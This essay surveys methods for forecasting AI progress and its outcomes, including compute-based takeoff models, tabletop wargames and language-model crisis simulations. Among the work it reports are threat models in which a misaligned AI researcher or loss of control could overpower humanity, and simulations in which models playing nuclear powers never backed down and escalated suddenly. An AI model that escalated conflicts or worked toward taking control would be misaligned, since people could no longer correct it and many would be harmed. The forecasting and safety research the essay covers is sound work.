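Some of the parameter values come from data. The AI Futures Project describes the rest as "intuitive guesses" and lets visitors to its website change them. Each forecast from the model therefore depends on who chose the values. In December 2025, Lifland's settings gave a median date of late 2030 for the Automated Coder, while Kokotajlo's gave 2029. They used the same equations, but Kokotajlo told a reader of the project's blog that he and Lifland prefer different settings for various parameters.

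Neither of them adopted the model's output unchanged. Lifland moved his median for the Automated Coder to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. His final distribution has a 10% chance of arrival by mid-2027 and a 90% chance by 2085, whereas the model's output reached 90% by 2062. He adjusted the later stages toward faster progress, raising the chance of going from the Automated Coder to superintelligence in under three years from the model's 43% to 60%, partly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design and production.

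Kokotajlo kept his median but widened the distribution on both sides. He wrote that he did not trust the model very much, but that he trusted no other single method more. These manual adjustments are reasonable, but a reader who wants the simulation's own results needs the unadjusted figures.

### Fixing one parameter

The easiest way to explore the model is to move one slider and leave the others fixed. When Kokotajlo replaced the accelerating time-horizon trend with a steady exponential, the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder moved from 2029 to 2034. With a steady exponential and the faster doubling time of about four months that METR's recent data suggested, the predicted date was 2030.

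He doubted whether he should have left the other parameters unchanged, including the time horizon an AI needs to count as an Automated Coder, for which his guesses ranged from a month to a hundred years. He argued that a steady exponential changes what a time horizon means, so the old threshold may no longer suit the new curve. A slider can be moved independently even when the quantity it represents depends on the others.

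METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses a reduced version of the AI Futures Model to compare whole ensembles, whereas moving a slider compares two individual worlds. Thomas Kwa, who wrote it, objected that the full model has 33 parameters and that changing just one, which governs how fast the doublings get easier, could move the arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

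Kwa's version has eight parameters and no time horizon. It tracks f, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, and assumes people remain the bottleneck on the rest. Research labour then speeds up by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − f), which is 2 when AI does half the tasks and 100 when it does 99%. The share approaches 100% but never reaches it. Kwa also left out superhuman research taste to make the result err towards slow progress.

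Five of his assumptions are ranges. For example, he assumes that f was between 25% and 50% in January 2026, that β is between 0.3 and 1, and that software must become about 4.5 to 67 times as efficient to raise f from 50% to 73%. The computer draws a value from each range, with the middle of the range more likely than the ends, and runs the equations. In the median run, AI can do 99% of AI research tasks in 2032.

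Kwa then fixed each parameter in turn at a series of values, sampled the others and recorded the median date each time. Fixing β at 0.9, near the top of its range, moves the median only to 2034. The median reaches 2036 only if the required improvement in software exceeds a factor of about 37. The split between labour and compute has little effect on the median, because both are growing quickly. METR's results therefore show that the assumptions worth debating are how fast ideas get harder to find and how readily better systems turn into automated work.

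### Keeping only the runs that match new evidence

The AI Futures Project has also selected simulations by their results. In its December 2025 model, 17% of simulations had an intelligence explosion at least as aggressive as the one in the older *AI 2027* model. Among simulations in which AI surpassed the best human coders in 2027, the share was about 35%. Early arrival and fast growth tend to occur together partly because some parameters speed up both, and partly because the team sampled related parameters with correlations between them.

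In November 2026, METR published the findings of an 11-week investigation at Anthropic that used this technique. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's main estimate that benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

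Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimated that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. Even under Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the team, their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect so soon. They left the equations and distributions unchanged and kept only the runs that matched the new figure. In those runs, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. When they also required a factor of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates moved later because the remaining runs were accelerating less steeply.

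There are good reasons not to rely heavily on the February date. METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up between 1.3 and 3. If AI caused 80% of the increase in each case, the factor to match could be between about 1.2 and 2.6, whereas the filter used 1.7. Outsiders also cannot check the estimate properly. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from METR's report as commercially sensitive.

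The surviving runs also come from the edge of a distribution that had just performed badly. They match one observation, but possibly for the wrong reason. Lifland and colleagues looked for the model's error but reached no firm conclusion. Their simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, and each forecaster ultimately predicted that the Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive during 2027.

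### Davidson's takeoff model and GATE

The AI Futures Model belongs to a family of models that measure AI progress in effective compute. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra used the human brain as a guide to estimate how much compute it would take to train an AI as capable as a person, and arrived at a median date of about 2050. Tom Davidson's 2023 report extended her method by adding AI's effect on its own development.

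In a report published by Open Philanthropy, Davidson asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could perform all of them. His best guess is that this requires 10,000 times as much effective compute. In the median simulation it takes three years, so effective compute has to grow more than twentyfold a year on average. Two kinds of feedback make this possible in the model. Investors spend more as AI becomes useful, and AI takes over a growing share of research on software and chips.

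One large structural difference between the models is that Davidson's includes research on chips and the AI Futures Model does not. Davidson's model also has no separate quantity for research taste, unlike the AI Futures Model. It divides research into many tasks and counts how many of them AI can do.

Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, programmed the model and ran the simulations. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a Monte Carlo analysis with 10,000 sets of parameter values, sampled according to Davidson's own beliefs. *Monte Carlo analysis* reports an 89% chance of full economic automation before 2100 and a 74% chance of a "slow takeoff". The median computation needed to train the final system is about 10^36 operations with 2022 algorithms.

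A chart in the report, now on the website of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), plots each sampled world as a single point. The horizontal axis shows the year in which AI could perform all cognitive tasks, and the vertical axis shows how many years AI took to get there from being able to perform only 20% of them.

Epoch AI also ran an "aggressive" version that changed the distribution for the amount of computation needed for full automation and left the other assumptions as they were. This is similar to pinning, except that the analyst shifts an assumption's distribution instead of fixing its value. The change in the results shows how much they depend on that assumption.

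With its original settings, Davidson's model gave a date of about 2040 for artificial general intelligence, which is now mainly of historical interest. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares the inputs with later data and finds that Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and the price of computation. But they expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, and the later figure was 200%. The AI Futures Project reports that the same model with newer data gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s, so the whole difference comes from the inputs.

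Epoch AI's later model, GATE, also starts from a compute requirement and divides research into tasks, but it models the wider economy in more detail. As AI does more of the economy's work, output grows, and a richer economy can pay for more chips and research. The AI Futures Model does not include this feedback. With every parameter set to its median, GATE reaches artificial general intelligence in 2034. This is a single scenario, so it shows no range of outcomes, and its date may differ from the median of a full set of samples.

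Experts also disagree about GATE's structure. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who reviewed the paper for Epoch AI, wrote that he probably disagreed substantially with its modelling choices and emphasis. Drawing more samples from the model would not settle that disagreement.

| Model | What varies between runs | An assumption that stays fixed | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, Lifland's settings (December 2025) | Parameters for automation, research taste and software progress | AI does not speed up chip design or production | Median for the Automated Coder: late 2030 |
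| METR's simpler model (February 2026) | Five ranges, including β and the current share of automated tasks | Growth paths for compute and human labour | Median for 99% automation of AI research: 2032 |
| Davidson's model (2023) | 10,000 sets of values based on his beliefs | Training runs do not get longer | 89% chance of full automation before 2100 |
| GATE, median run | Nothing | Every parameter | Artificial general intelligence in 2034 |

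### From dates to end states

None of the headline results in the table gives the share of worlds that turn out well, turn out badly or end in extinction. "Slow takeoff" describes only the speed of the transition, not whether it ends well. *AI 2027* did have endings, including one in which AI wipes out humanity, but they were written as part of the story. When the new model appeared, The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* noted that the model gave a later date for superintelligence, 2034, and no date for AI domination.

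To get end states, an analyst has to add another model to the simulation. This model must take a history of AI progress and output whether developers manage to align their systems, who controls those systems, and whether people survive if nobody controls them. The simplest version is a table of conditional probabilities.

Lifland's adjusted forecast gives a 30% chance of less than a year between the Automated Coder and superintelligence. Suppose an analyst thinks the risk of extinction is 40% in those fast worlds and 10% in the others. The total risk is then 19% (0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 10%). A second analyst who accepts the same simulation but halves both risks gets 9.5%. Using Lifland's unadjusted output, which had 26% fast worlds, would lower the first analyst's total only to 17.8%. In this example, the total depends far more on the two invented risk estimates than on the simulation, which may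 contain dozens of parameters.

People usually supply this last part by judgment. Mother Jones quotes Cotra, who now works at METR, as expecting that systems emerging from the feedback loop could "very easily overpower human civilization in a conflict". The magazine adds that many premises behind such warnings remain hotly contested. Lifland and colleagues write that companies are not on track to align a Superhuman AI Researcher, and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would put humanity in an extremely bad position. Both claims may be right, but neither is an output of the AI Futures Model, which has no variable for alignment.

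The end state is often vague. After METR's findings, Lifland said he was very worried that humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by the blogger Zvi, records the replies. One commentator asked what losing control means, and an OpenAI employee said some people mean total extinction and others something milder, such as a gradual loss of influence. An ensemble sorted by outcome would put these in separate classes. Zvi distinguishes between the time until AI has a given ability (the only one the simulations above estimate), the time until people can no longer change the course of events, the time until a visible takeover, and the time until everyone is dead.

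Structured surveys can make this link more explicit. METR (2025) ran a pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute in which 8 experts and 10 superforecasters predicted the effects of several hypothetical test results. In one question, they assumed that AI would match top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027 and estimated the probability that the rate of progress would then more than triple. The institute's 2026 panel came closer to end states by estimating the risk of catastrophe under slow and under rapid progress. An analyst could attach such estimates to the slow and fast runs of a simulation. These estimates would still be judgments, but other people could see and replace them.

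A table attached at the end also has the tree's difficulty with feedback. If the analyst considers accidents and the regulation they might provoke only after the simulation has finished, they cannot affect its dates.

### Assumptions fixed without a slider

Every model holds some things constant because its equations leave them out. Davidson's model ignored changes in the length of training runs, as Astral Codex Ten points out. This amounts to assuming that training runs stay the same length. Kwa names the measurement of algorithmic progress as one of two key uncertainties in METR's model, but his list of assumptions gives software efficiency a single starting growth rate of fivefold a year. Fixed assumptions like these narrow the range of results, and readers can't see that effect by looking at the range.

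The most important assumption that these forecasts fix with little comment is that people won't deliberately slow AI progress by a substantial amount. Lifland and colleagues add in brackets that their prediction for 2027 is "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". Similarly, Kwa thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it.

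Events in 2026 made that condition harder to take for granted. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in the summer, as Axios reported in August. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary global slowdown. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia disagreed.

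A two-week pause is too short to count as "substantial", and it makes little difference to a distribution that stretches from 2027 to 2085. The filtered forecast is more sensitive to pauses because in November 2026 its median date was only three months away. A six-month pause would have extended that to nine months.

The assumption is also least reliable in the fastest worlds, where companies and governments would see the most alarming evidence and have the strongest reason to intervene, although they would also have the least time to do so. Davidson's model includes a social reaction to AI progress, but only in the form of more investment. A fuller simulation would also let alarm reduce investment or stop training.

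Without such a simulation, a reader can roughly correct a forecast that assumes no slowdown. For example, if a Superhuman AI Researcher has a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 without a slowdown, and there is a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to rule that out, the overall chance is 42% (0.7 × 60%). Lifland and colleagues would like a slowdown to be much more likely. Their post assumes there will be none, but it urges an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

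## Games and language models as generators of worlds

A tree or a simulation follows rules that the analyst wrote in advance, while people in a game decide what happens as they go along. Players choose what a government or company does next based on the current state of an imagined world, and an umpire decides the result. They can respond to an accident by signing a treaty, or to a treaty by starting a secret project, even if nobody has written an equation for it. The simulations of AI progress lack this kind of reaction. But games take hours and need willing players, so some researchers now give the players' roles to large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots.

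### One turn of a game

*Intelligence Rising* is a tabletop exercise about a race to build advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 games that three of the exercise's designers ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Most games have 8 to 12 players in four teams. Two teams play the governments of the United States and China, and the other two play technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn covers two years.

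1. Opening assumptions. Each team has scores for soft, hard and cyber power (roughly, influence, military strength and hacking ability). A chart shows which AI technologies lead to which, and global stability starts at 7 out of 10.

2. Moves. Each team describes up to two policy actions in its own words and divides its research effort among AI projects. All teams commit themselves before they see the others' moves, and they can keep their own moves secret.

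3. Ruling. The facilitator, who acts as umpire, resolves all the moves together. If one team tries to hack another, for example, the result depends on both sides' cyber power and a roll of the dice. The next turn starts from the new situation.

4. Ending. When a team deploys the most advanced AI in the game, the facilitator rolls to determine whether it is safe. If several teams deploy such systems, each needs its own roll, and a single unsafe system leads to a bad ending. The facilitator then narrates the outcome and should record the main events on a form.

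The dice strongly affect how a game ends. If each system has a 70% chance of being safe, a game with one deployment ends well 70% of the time, and a game with two ends well only 49% of the time. The players influence how many systems are deployed and how much safety research comes first, but the facilitator judges how safe each system is likely to be. The share of good endings would therefore partly reflect the facilitators' views on how hard alignment is.

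### What recurred

In almost every game where research was public, the technology companies ended up racing each other. The teams usually split into an American and a Chinese bloc, and global stability often fell to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. In the few games with an agreement to slow down or develop the technology jointly, at least one party usually broke it. The facilitators explicitly offered teams the choice to delay deployment in almost all games, but imminent safety concerns never led a team to do so.

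In quite a few games, the bloc that was losing the race attacked the leader to stop it from deploying its system. This could happen even when the leader had done careful safety work, because the rival feared permanent domination by a foreign power. Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to regard guaranteeing each state's autonomy as critical. A chain about power-seeking AI, such as Carlsmith's, leaves out this kind of war, so an analyst could add it to a probability tree as a new branch.

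The games in RAND's *Infinite Potential* series start from a crisis that has already begun. Between April 2025 and May 2026, RAND ran 26 games about an economic crisis and about business and civil society. A typical game lasted two hours and had 10 to 16 players, including former officials, business leaders and AI policy experts. In nearly every game, players warned that AI could displace whole categories of workers faster than retraining and unemployment programmes could respond. They also expected income tax revenue to shrink just as demand for public spending rose. They found no easy answer to competition with China, because adopting AI quickly could worsen unrest at home, while slowing down could mean falling behind economically.

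These games resemble a pinned ensemble because the designers put the disruption into the premise. Frequent warnings about unemployment therefore show which public institutions well-informed people expect to fail if mass unemployment happens, but not that it is likely.

### Why the patterns are not frequencies

The finding that "quite a few games ended in an attack" does not give a reliable probability of war. A sample of 43 games would leave a wide margin of error even if the players had been chosen at random, and they were not. Most groups arranged their own games, usually after hearing about *Intelligence Rising* by word of mouth. All five conference games took place at events run for the Effective Altruism community, which is unusually concerned about AI risk. At least 39 games included people with expert knowledge, which makes the moves more realistic but the players less typical.

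The players also had to imagine how other people would behave. Those playing the Chinese government tended to take AI safety seriously, but the players came mainly from the United States and Europe, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how the real Chinese government would act. Even American players had difficulty switching from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other.

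The games were also not independent of one another, because the same three people designed the exercise, ran it and interpreted the results, and they regularly compared notes. Completed forms exist for only 17 of the 43 games, so the list of recurring patterns relies partly on memory. The designers also deliberately made AI progress faster in the games than they expected in reality, although real progress later turned out closer to the games' pace than they had thought.

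An unusual game can still be useful, because one plausible sequence of moves is enough to show that an analyst has overlooked a route. But a few dozen games are too few to estimate how often the world would follow that route.

### Putting a world into a prompt

A program can assemble a language model's instructions for each world. The fixed premise, for example that AI systems are very hard to align, appears in every prompt. The program draws the other details from their distributions and adds them as sentences, so one world may have three leading companies and another two. The model can then write the whole story at once, or the program can give each government and company its own prompt, collect their moves and pass the results on to the next turn.

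At the end, the program has to classify the world. If it has tracked facts such as the number of survivors, a fixed rule can classify it. If the ending is only prose, a person or another language model has to compare it with written definitions of good, bad and extinct. An analyst who uses a model for this should check a sample of its decisions by hand.

A premise in a prompt is less reliable than a value in an equation, because the premise may not affect the model's output. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compares the decisions of 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China with those of teams simulated by language models. Even extreme descriptions of the simulated players, such as "pacifist" or "aggressive sociopath", made no significant difference to the simulated teams' decisions. An analyst who sampled this trait would therefore have added little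 or no variety to the scenarios.

The opposite problem is that details that should be irrelevant can change the result. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, had models play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. They gave the models the same description as prose, a list or a table. Changing only the format shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by up to 76 percentage points, while the same change shifted another model's rate by 1 point.

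### Automated crisis games

No sound study appears to have run many automated games about an AI crisis. The closest work is about war. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three language models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear attack. The program occasionally replaced the chosen action with a more aggressive one to represent an accident.

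No model ever gave in or withdrew, though some reduced the level of violence. The winner depended strongly on the scenario. Against other models, Claude Sonnet 4 won all six of its games without a deadline but only two of the six with one. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. The scenarios differed in other ways too, so the deadline may not explain the whole reversal. A single result pooled from all 21 games would mostly reflect the mix of models and scenarios that Payne chose.

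*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) summarises an earlier experiment in which language models played eight nations through a 14-day crisis. They chose from 27 set actions after a neutral start, an invasion or a cyberattack. All five models tested were prone to sudden escalation. The one that escalated most was the only one without training on human feedback, the stage in which people rate a model's answers to make its behaviour more acceptable. When analysts choose a model, they therefore also fix an assumption about how it was trained.

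### Searching through AI policies

Language models can also compare policies within a fixed set of stories. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, studied political manipulation, unemployment and media sensationalism caused by generative AI. GPT-4 had written three short scenarios for each harm, set about five years ahead in the United States. Members of the public rated the scenarios and proposed countermeasures. They suggested 31 for political manipulation alone, which gives 2^31, or more than two billion, possible combinations.

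Barnett and colleagues searched these combinations with a genetic algorithm, a method modelled on evolution. It starts with random sets of policies, gives each a score, and combines parts of the higher-scoring sets to form the next generation, with occasional random changes. It stops when several generations have brought no improvement. The score is:

F = αM − βC + γD

M is the reduction in harm, C the cost of the policies and D their popularity with the public. The weights α, β and γ represent how much each matters to the user. To find M, a language model rewrites the scenarios as if the policies were in force, and a model then rates how severe and widespread the harm is in the original and rewritten versions.

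With equal weights, the search usually selected only one or two popular measures of low or moderate cost. When only harm reduction counted, it selected 11 measures on average. Whenever cost had no weight, two thirds of the runs included at least one measure that the researchers, acting as the expert panel, had judged legally or technically unworkable.

On a test set of 18 scenarios, the model's severity ratings correlated at 0.79 with people's average ratings. But individuals hardly agreed with one another on the larger set of scenarios used to develop the rating prompts, where the average reliability score was 0.07. The model's ratings therefore approximate an average across people who disagreed widely. Barnett and colleagues also stress that M measures perceived, not actual, harm reduction. Given a prompt in which a law is in force, a model may simply write a story in which the law works.

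The search varies the policies but keeps the same three stories for each harm, so it can't show how a set of policies would perform in other futures. Each search took a couple of days and cost between $60 and $180.

### Comparing simulations with the record

*GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tests predictions about AI policies against documented events. It contains 1,233 laws and other policy documents, and people annotated 679 cases for evaluation. The predictions cover whether a measure passes, which of 34 kinds of stakeholder it affects, and whether it helps or harms each one.

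It also allows a direct test of whether simulating separate actors improves a forecast. In that test, using separate agents made the predictions worse. One model that considered all the actors together scored 0.77 out of 1 for the direction of the effects, while separate agents with the same evidence scored 0.65, or 0.70 after three rounds of messages between them. Training a small model on past cases did improve its predictions. Simulated negotiations can still be used to explore how a coalition might form.

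Predictions of whether a measure would pass scored 0.86 when based only on where the measure came from, where guessing scores 0.5. A model given the text scored 0.80, and adding earlier events raised this to 0.89. Without the score based on origin alone, 0.80 would have looked like good evidence that the model understood politics.

Even a good score on GPS-Bench would give only limited support to simulations of catastrophe. The benchmark covers ordinary policies. It also doesn't score the chain of events between a policy and its effects, so a model can give the right answer for the wrong reason. Newer models are also hard to test on old cases, because their training data may contain the outcomes. Le and colleagues have therefore stored 68 predictions about undecided measures to check after the current US Congress ends in January 2027.

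### A thousand runs of one model

Repeated calls to one language model draw on the same training and tend to produce the same plots. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) compared stories by people and by ten models, using 44 writing prompts from an online forum. Each comparison took a reference story and judged which of two others had the more similar plot. When one of the two came from the same source as the reference, it was chosen 80–90% of the time for most models, but 31% of the time for human writers. Raising the models' randomness setting or telling them what to avoid did little to reduce the repetition.

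These were short pieces of fiction, and the evidence on other kinds of text is less clear. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports both repetition within models and similarity between them. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) objects that answers to the same question look alike even when their ideas differ. On the similarity measure, 20–32% of pairs with different ideas passed the threshold, though the original pairs passed it two to three times as often. The critique leaves open whether the "hivemind" is real, but it finds that changing the prompt increases the measured variety of the answers.

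Even moderate similarity between runs greatly reduces what extra runs add. If the errors in any two runs have a correlation of 0.1, the average of 1,000 runs is only about as informative as the average of 10 independent ones (1,000 ÷ (1 + 999 × 0.1)). More runs give a more precise measurement of what this model writes in response to these prompts, but they don't correct a mistake that all the runs share.

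### Checking whether the worlds are believable for good reasons

Researchers had trouble validating simulated societies long before language models. In an agent-based model, many simulated individuals follow simple rules, and the modeller observes the resulting patterns. Critics complained that the rules often reflected the modeller's assumptions and that the models could be made to fit almost any data. Larooij and Törnberg (2025) argue in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* that language models may make this worse. Readers can inspect a written rule, but nobody can fully trace why a language model chose an action. The model may also rely on stereotypes, or repeat events from its training data instead of working out what the simulated actors would do. For AI futures, that data presumably includes much science fiction about machines taking over.

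Of the 35 studies that Larooij and Törnberg reviewed, 15 judged their simulations by plausibility alone, according to Le and colleagues. Language models are good at producing plausible text, so a convincing story is poor evidence that the simulation behind it is accurate. Even when each simulated individual seems believable, the range of behaviour across the population can be wrong. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) cites a review in which most of the studies that measured variation found less of it in simulated populations than in human ones. An ensemble with this defect would probably make unusual outcomes look rarer than they are.

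Analysts can partly address these problems. Ye and colleagues recommend varying both a simulation's design and its prompt wording to see which results hold, with the strictest checks for claims about policy. An analyst can also run several models and report their results separately, because an average could hide a disagreement as large as the one over prompt format. Models that agree may still share the same mistake. It is safer to have the program generate chance events, as Payne did with accidents, than to leave them to the prompt, because the program will draw them at the stated rate.

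Comparing simulated games with human ones is another useful check. *Human vs. Machine* found that the experts and the simulated teams agreed considerably overall but differed significantly in individual actions and strategy. In Le and colleagues' simulations, none of the 77 coalitions the agents formed crossed the line between the United States and China, and the human players of *Intelligence Rising* usually split the same way. But when Le and colleagues instructed the agents to reach across that line, 37 of 72 coalitions did. The human players and the models may also have drawn on the same published accounts of US–Chinese rivalry, in which case their agreement is not independent evidence of how the two governments would behave.

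## Choosing and sampling the free assumptions

Whichever model generates the worlds, an analyst has to decide which assumptions vary, what values they can take and which values can occur together. The analyst starts by listing parameters, and any assumption not on the list stays fixed in every world.

### Cutting down the list

In 2025 the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, published a detailed account of how it made such a list for a set of AI scenarios. Its researchers began with 25 candidates, choosing each because a change in it could alter major decisions, such as where to direct billions in AI investment or what an international agreement should cover.

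They then checked the parameters for causal independence. They dropped job losses because these largely follow from how autonomous AI systems become, which another parameter partly covers, and public backlash because it matters mainly through its effects, such as making an international agreement more likely. Nine parameters remained: useful AI agents, automated AI research, guardrails against misuse, alignment methods that work even on very capable systems, a narrow American lead over China, a clear front-runner, powerful open-weight models (which anyone can download), an escalating US–China race, and a binding international agreement.

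Each of the nine is a yes-or-no question with a fairly precise definition. The agreement, for example, needs at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the European Union and China. These definitions help readers classify a world the same way, but yes-or-no answers hide differences of degree. A developer counts as a clear front-runner if it is 13 months ahead of its rivals but not if it is 11 months ahead.

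Another way to choose parameters is by how much learning each one's value would change a forecast. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, in *Conditional Trees*, interviewed 21 AI experts and 3 superforecasters for the Forecasting Research Institute. The interviews produced 75 questions whose answers would significantly change the participants' views on AI risk. The team then had people estimate each question's "value of information" for a forecast of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. A question has little value if its answer is already almost certain, or if the forecast would be the same either way.

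An analyst with a working model can test how much each parameter affects the result, as METR did with its simpler model, and fix the ones that barely affect it. Testing one parameter at a time can miss one that matters only in combination with another. For example, the number of competing companies might have a large effect if alignment is hard but none if it is easy.

### Ruling out impossible combinations

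Nine yes-or-no parameters give 512 combinations (2^9). The Centre for Future Generations checked pairs and triplets of parameters and discarded combinations that it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. It published four examples.

| Discarded combination | Reason |
|---|---|
| A clear front-runner, a narrow American lead over China, and no international agreement | Inconsistent: one developer cannot be a year ahead of everyone if the American lead is under a year |
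| An escalating US–China race without automated AI research | Implausible: governments would not give AI such priority without very fast gains |
| Powerful open-weight models without large-scale misuse | Plausible, but less relevant to policy |
| No reliable alignment method and no automated AI research | Less relevant, because weaker systems make misalignment less dangerous |

Only the first of these rules is close to a logical contradiction, and even that one assumes the leading developer is American. If a Chinese or European developer were a year ahead of everyone else, the American lead over China could still be narrow.

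The third rule makes sense for a short set of stories meant to prepare policymakers for trouble. In an ensemble, it would remove harmless worlds and keep harmful ones, which would inflate the share of bad outcomes.

The rules also change probabilities unintentionally. These four rules alone leave 210 of the 512 combinations. Automated AI research occurs in half of the original combinations but in 168 of the remaining ones, or 80%, because two of the rules remove only combinations without it. The Centre for Future Generations deliberately gives its scenarios no likelihoods, so this doesn't distort its claims. But an analyst who sampled evenly from the remaining combinations would raise the probability of automated research from 50% to 80% without new evidence. It is safer to set that probability first and then estimate how likely a race is with and without automated research.

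In *Advanced AI*, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) grouped the surviving combinations into about ten storylines and asked 20 experts to comment. Their drafts had assumed that an arms race would end in open conflict. After feedback that rival states might act more cautiously, they added an ending with a lasting standoff. The final five scenarios are The Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off. Each has two endings, and the scenarios differ mainly in how fast AI progresses and how many developers control the most advanced systems.

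With more parameters, there are too many combinations for anyone to read through. *Examining the Differential Risk from High-level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) maps AI futures with 14 variables, such as the speed of the transition, the type of developer and the strength of international governance. Fourteen variables with three values each give 4,782,969 combinations (3^14), which would take an expert about nine years to review at one minute each, without a break.

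Checking pairs of variables keeps the work manageable. Fourteen variables form 91 pairs (14 × 13 ÷ 2), and each pair has nine combinations of values, so the expert has 819 checks to make, which take less than 14 hours at one minute each. An impossible combination rules out every world that contains it. Kilian and colleagues actually gave four of their variables a fourth value, which raises the number of worlds to 15,116,544 but the number of checks only to 981.

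Ritchey (2015), in *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling*, distinguishes three grounds for excluding a pair. Some pairs are logically contradictory. In a model of Swedish bomb shelter policy, building shelters only in the largest cities contradicted giving everyone the same quality of shelter. Others conflict with what people know about the world, such as a plan to reduce earthquake damage by preventing earthquakes. People also exclude pairs on normative grounds, because they consider them bad practice or morally wrong. Normative exclusions are useful for designing a policy, but they don't belong in an ensemble of futures, because undesirable things can still happen.

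Ritchey reports that 1–10% of combinations usually survive. Models of the long-term future often keep more, because it is hard to be sure that a distant development is impossible. Ritchey also warns against excluding a pair of conditions that affect each other only through a third. For example, a public backlash might lead to a treaty, which might prevent a race. An analyst who therefore rules out any combination of a backlash and a race also loses the scenarios in which the backlash doesn't lead to a treaty.

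*Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024), a study of possible far-future civilisations, scored pairs of assumptions from 0 to 3 for consistency and kept only those that scored 2 or 3. A language model supplied arguments, and people made the decisions. This is a reasonable way to reach a few coherent scenarios, but an ensemble should give a low-scoring pair a low probability rather than exclude it as if it were impossible, since the rare combinations may include the catastrophic ones.

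### Where the distributions come from

Some parameters have useful data. For the amount of computation in the largest training run, the Centre for Future Generations started from a 2024 estimate of about 4.6 × 10^26 operations. Its scenarios assume that this amount initially grows by a factor of 2.5 to 3.5 a year. Six years of growth at the top rate would give a run more than eight times the 10^29 operations that Epoch AI considers feasible by 2030, so the Centre made growth slow over time. An analyst who sampled only from past growth rates would generate many worlds that exceed that limit.

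Other parameters, such as the difficulty of alignment, have no comparable record, so analysts ask experts. In Kilian's survey sheet, *AI Alternative Futures*, participants rated the likelihood of each value of the 14 variables on a five-step scale from "highly unlikely" to "highly likely". They also rated how each value would affect security if it happened. According to the instructions, the ratings are meant to create a continuum of risk and likelihood, not a prediction. To use them for sampling, an analyst would have to convert the words into probabilities that add up to 100% for each variable.

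For a quantity such as a date, asking for several points on the distribution is more informative. An expert might name the years by which an event has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening, and the analyst then fits a curve through the answers. Any errors in the expert's answers carry over into the curve, and experts have often predicted slower AI progress than actually occurred.

When neither data nor experts can support a distribution, the analyst can still choose a wide range and see what happens across it. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) gives the example of rolling a six-sided die after seeing only three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. Whatever is on the hidden sides, the chance of rolling a star is between one in six (17%) and four in six (67%). Reducing that range to a single probability requires a belief about the hidden sides. For example, someone who thinks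 each one is as likely as not to have a star would put the chance at about 42%.

The same distinction applies to an ensemble. If the input distributions express beliefs, a 30% share of bad worlds is a probability, at least for someone who accepts the model and those beliefs. If the inputs are only ranges to explore, 30% is the share of tested cases that ended badly, and testing more cases at the dangerous end would raise it. Such an ensemble can still show which input values lead to bad outcomes.

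Spreading worlds evenly across a range doesn't avoid this problem, because there is more than one way to be even. In METR's simpler model, the required gain in software efficiency ranged from a factor of about 4.5 to 67, and only factors above about 37 delayed the forecast to 2036. With equal weight on every number in the range, the chance of exceeding 37 is 48%. With equal weight on every doubling, which is at least as natural for a growth factor, it is 22%. (METR used neither.)

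### Writers and underwriters

Both elicitation methods work only for events that somebody has already thought of. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, argue that this is the main difficulty with AI risk, since many possible disasters have never happened and nobody has thought of them. They propose having some people imagine possible catastrophes and insurance underwriters quantify them.

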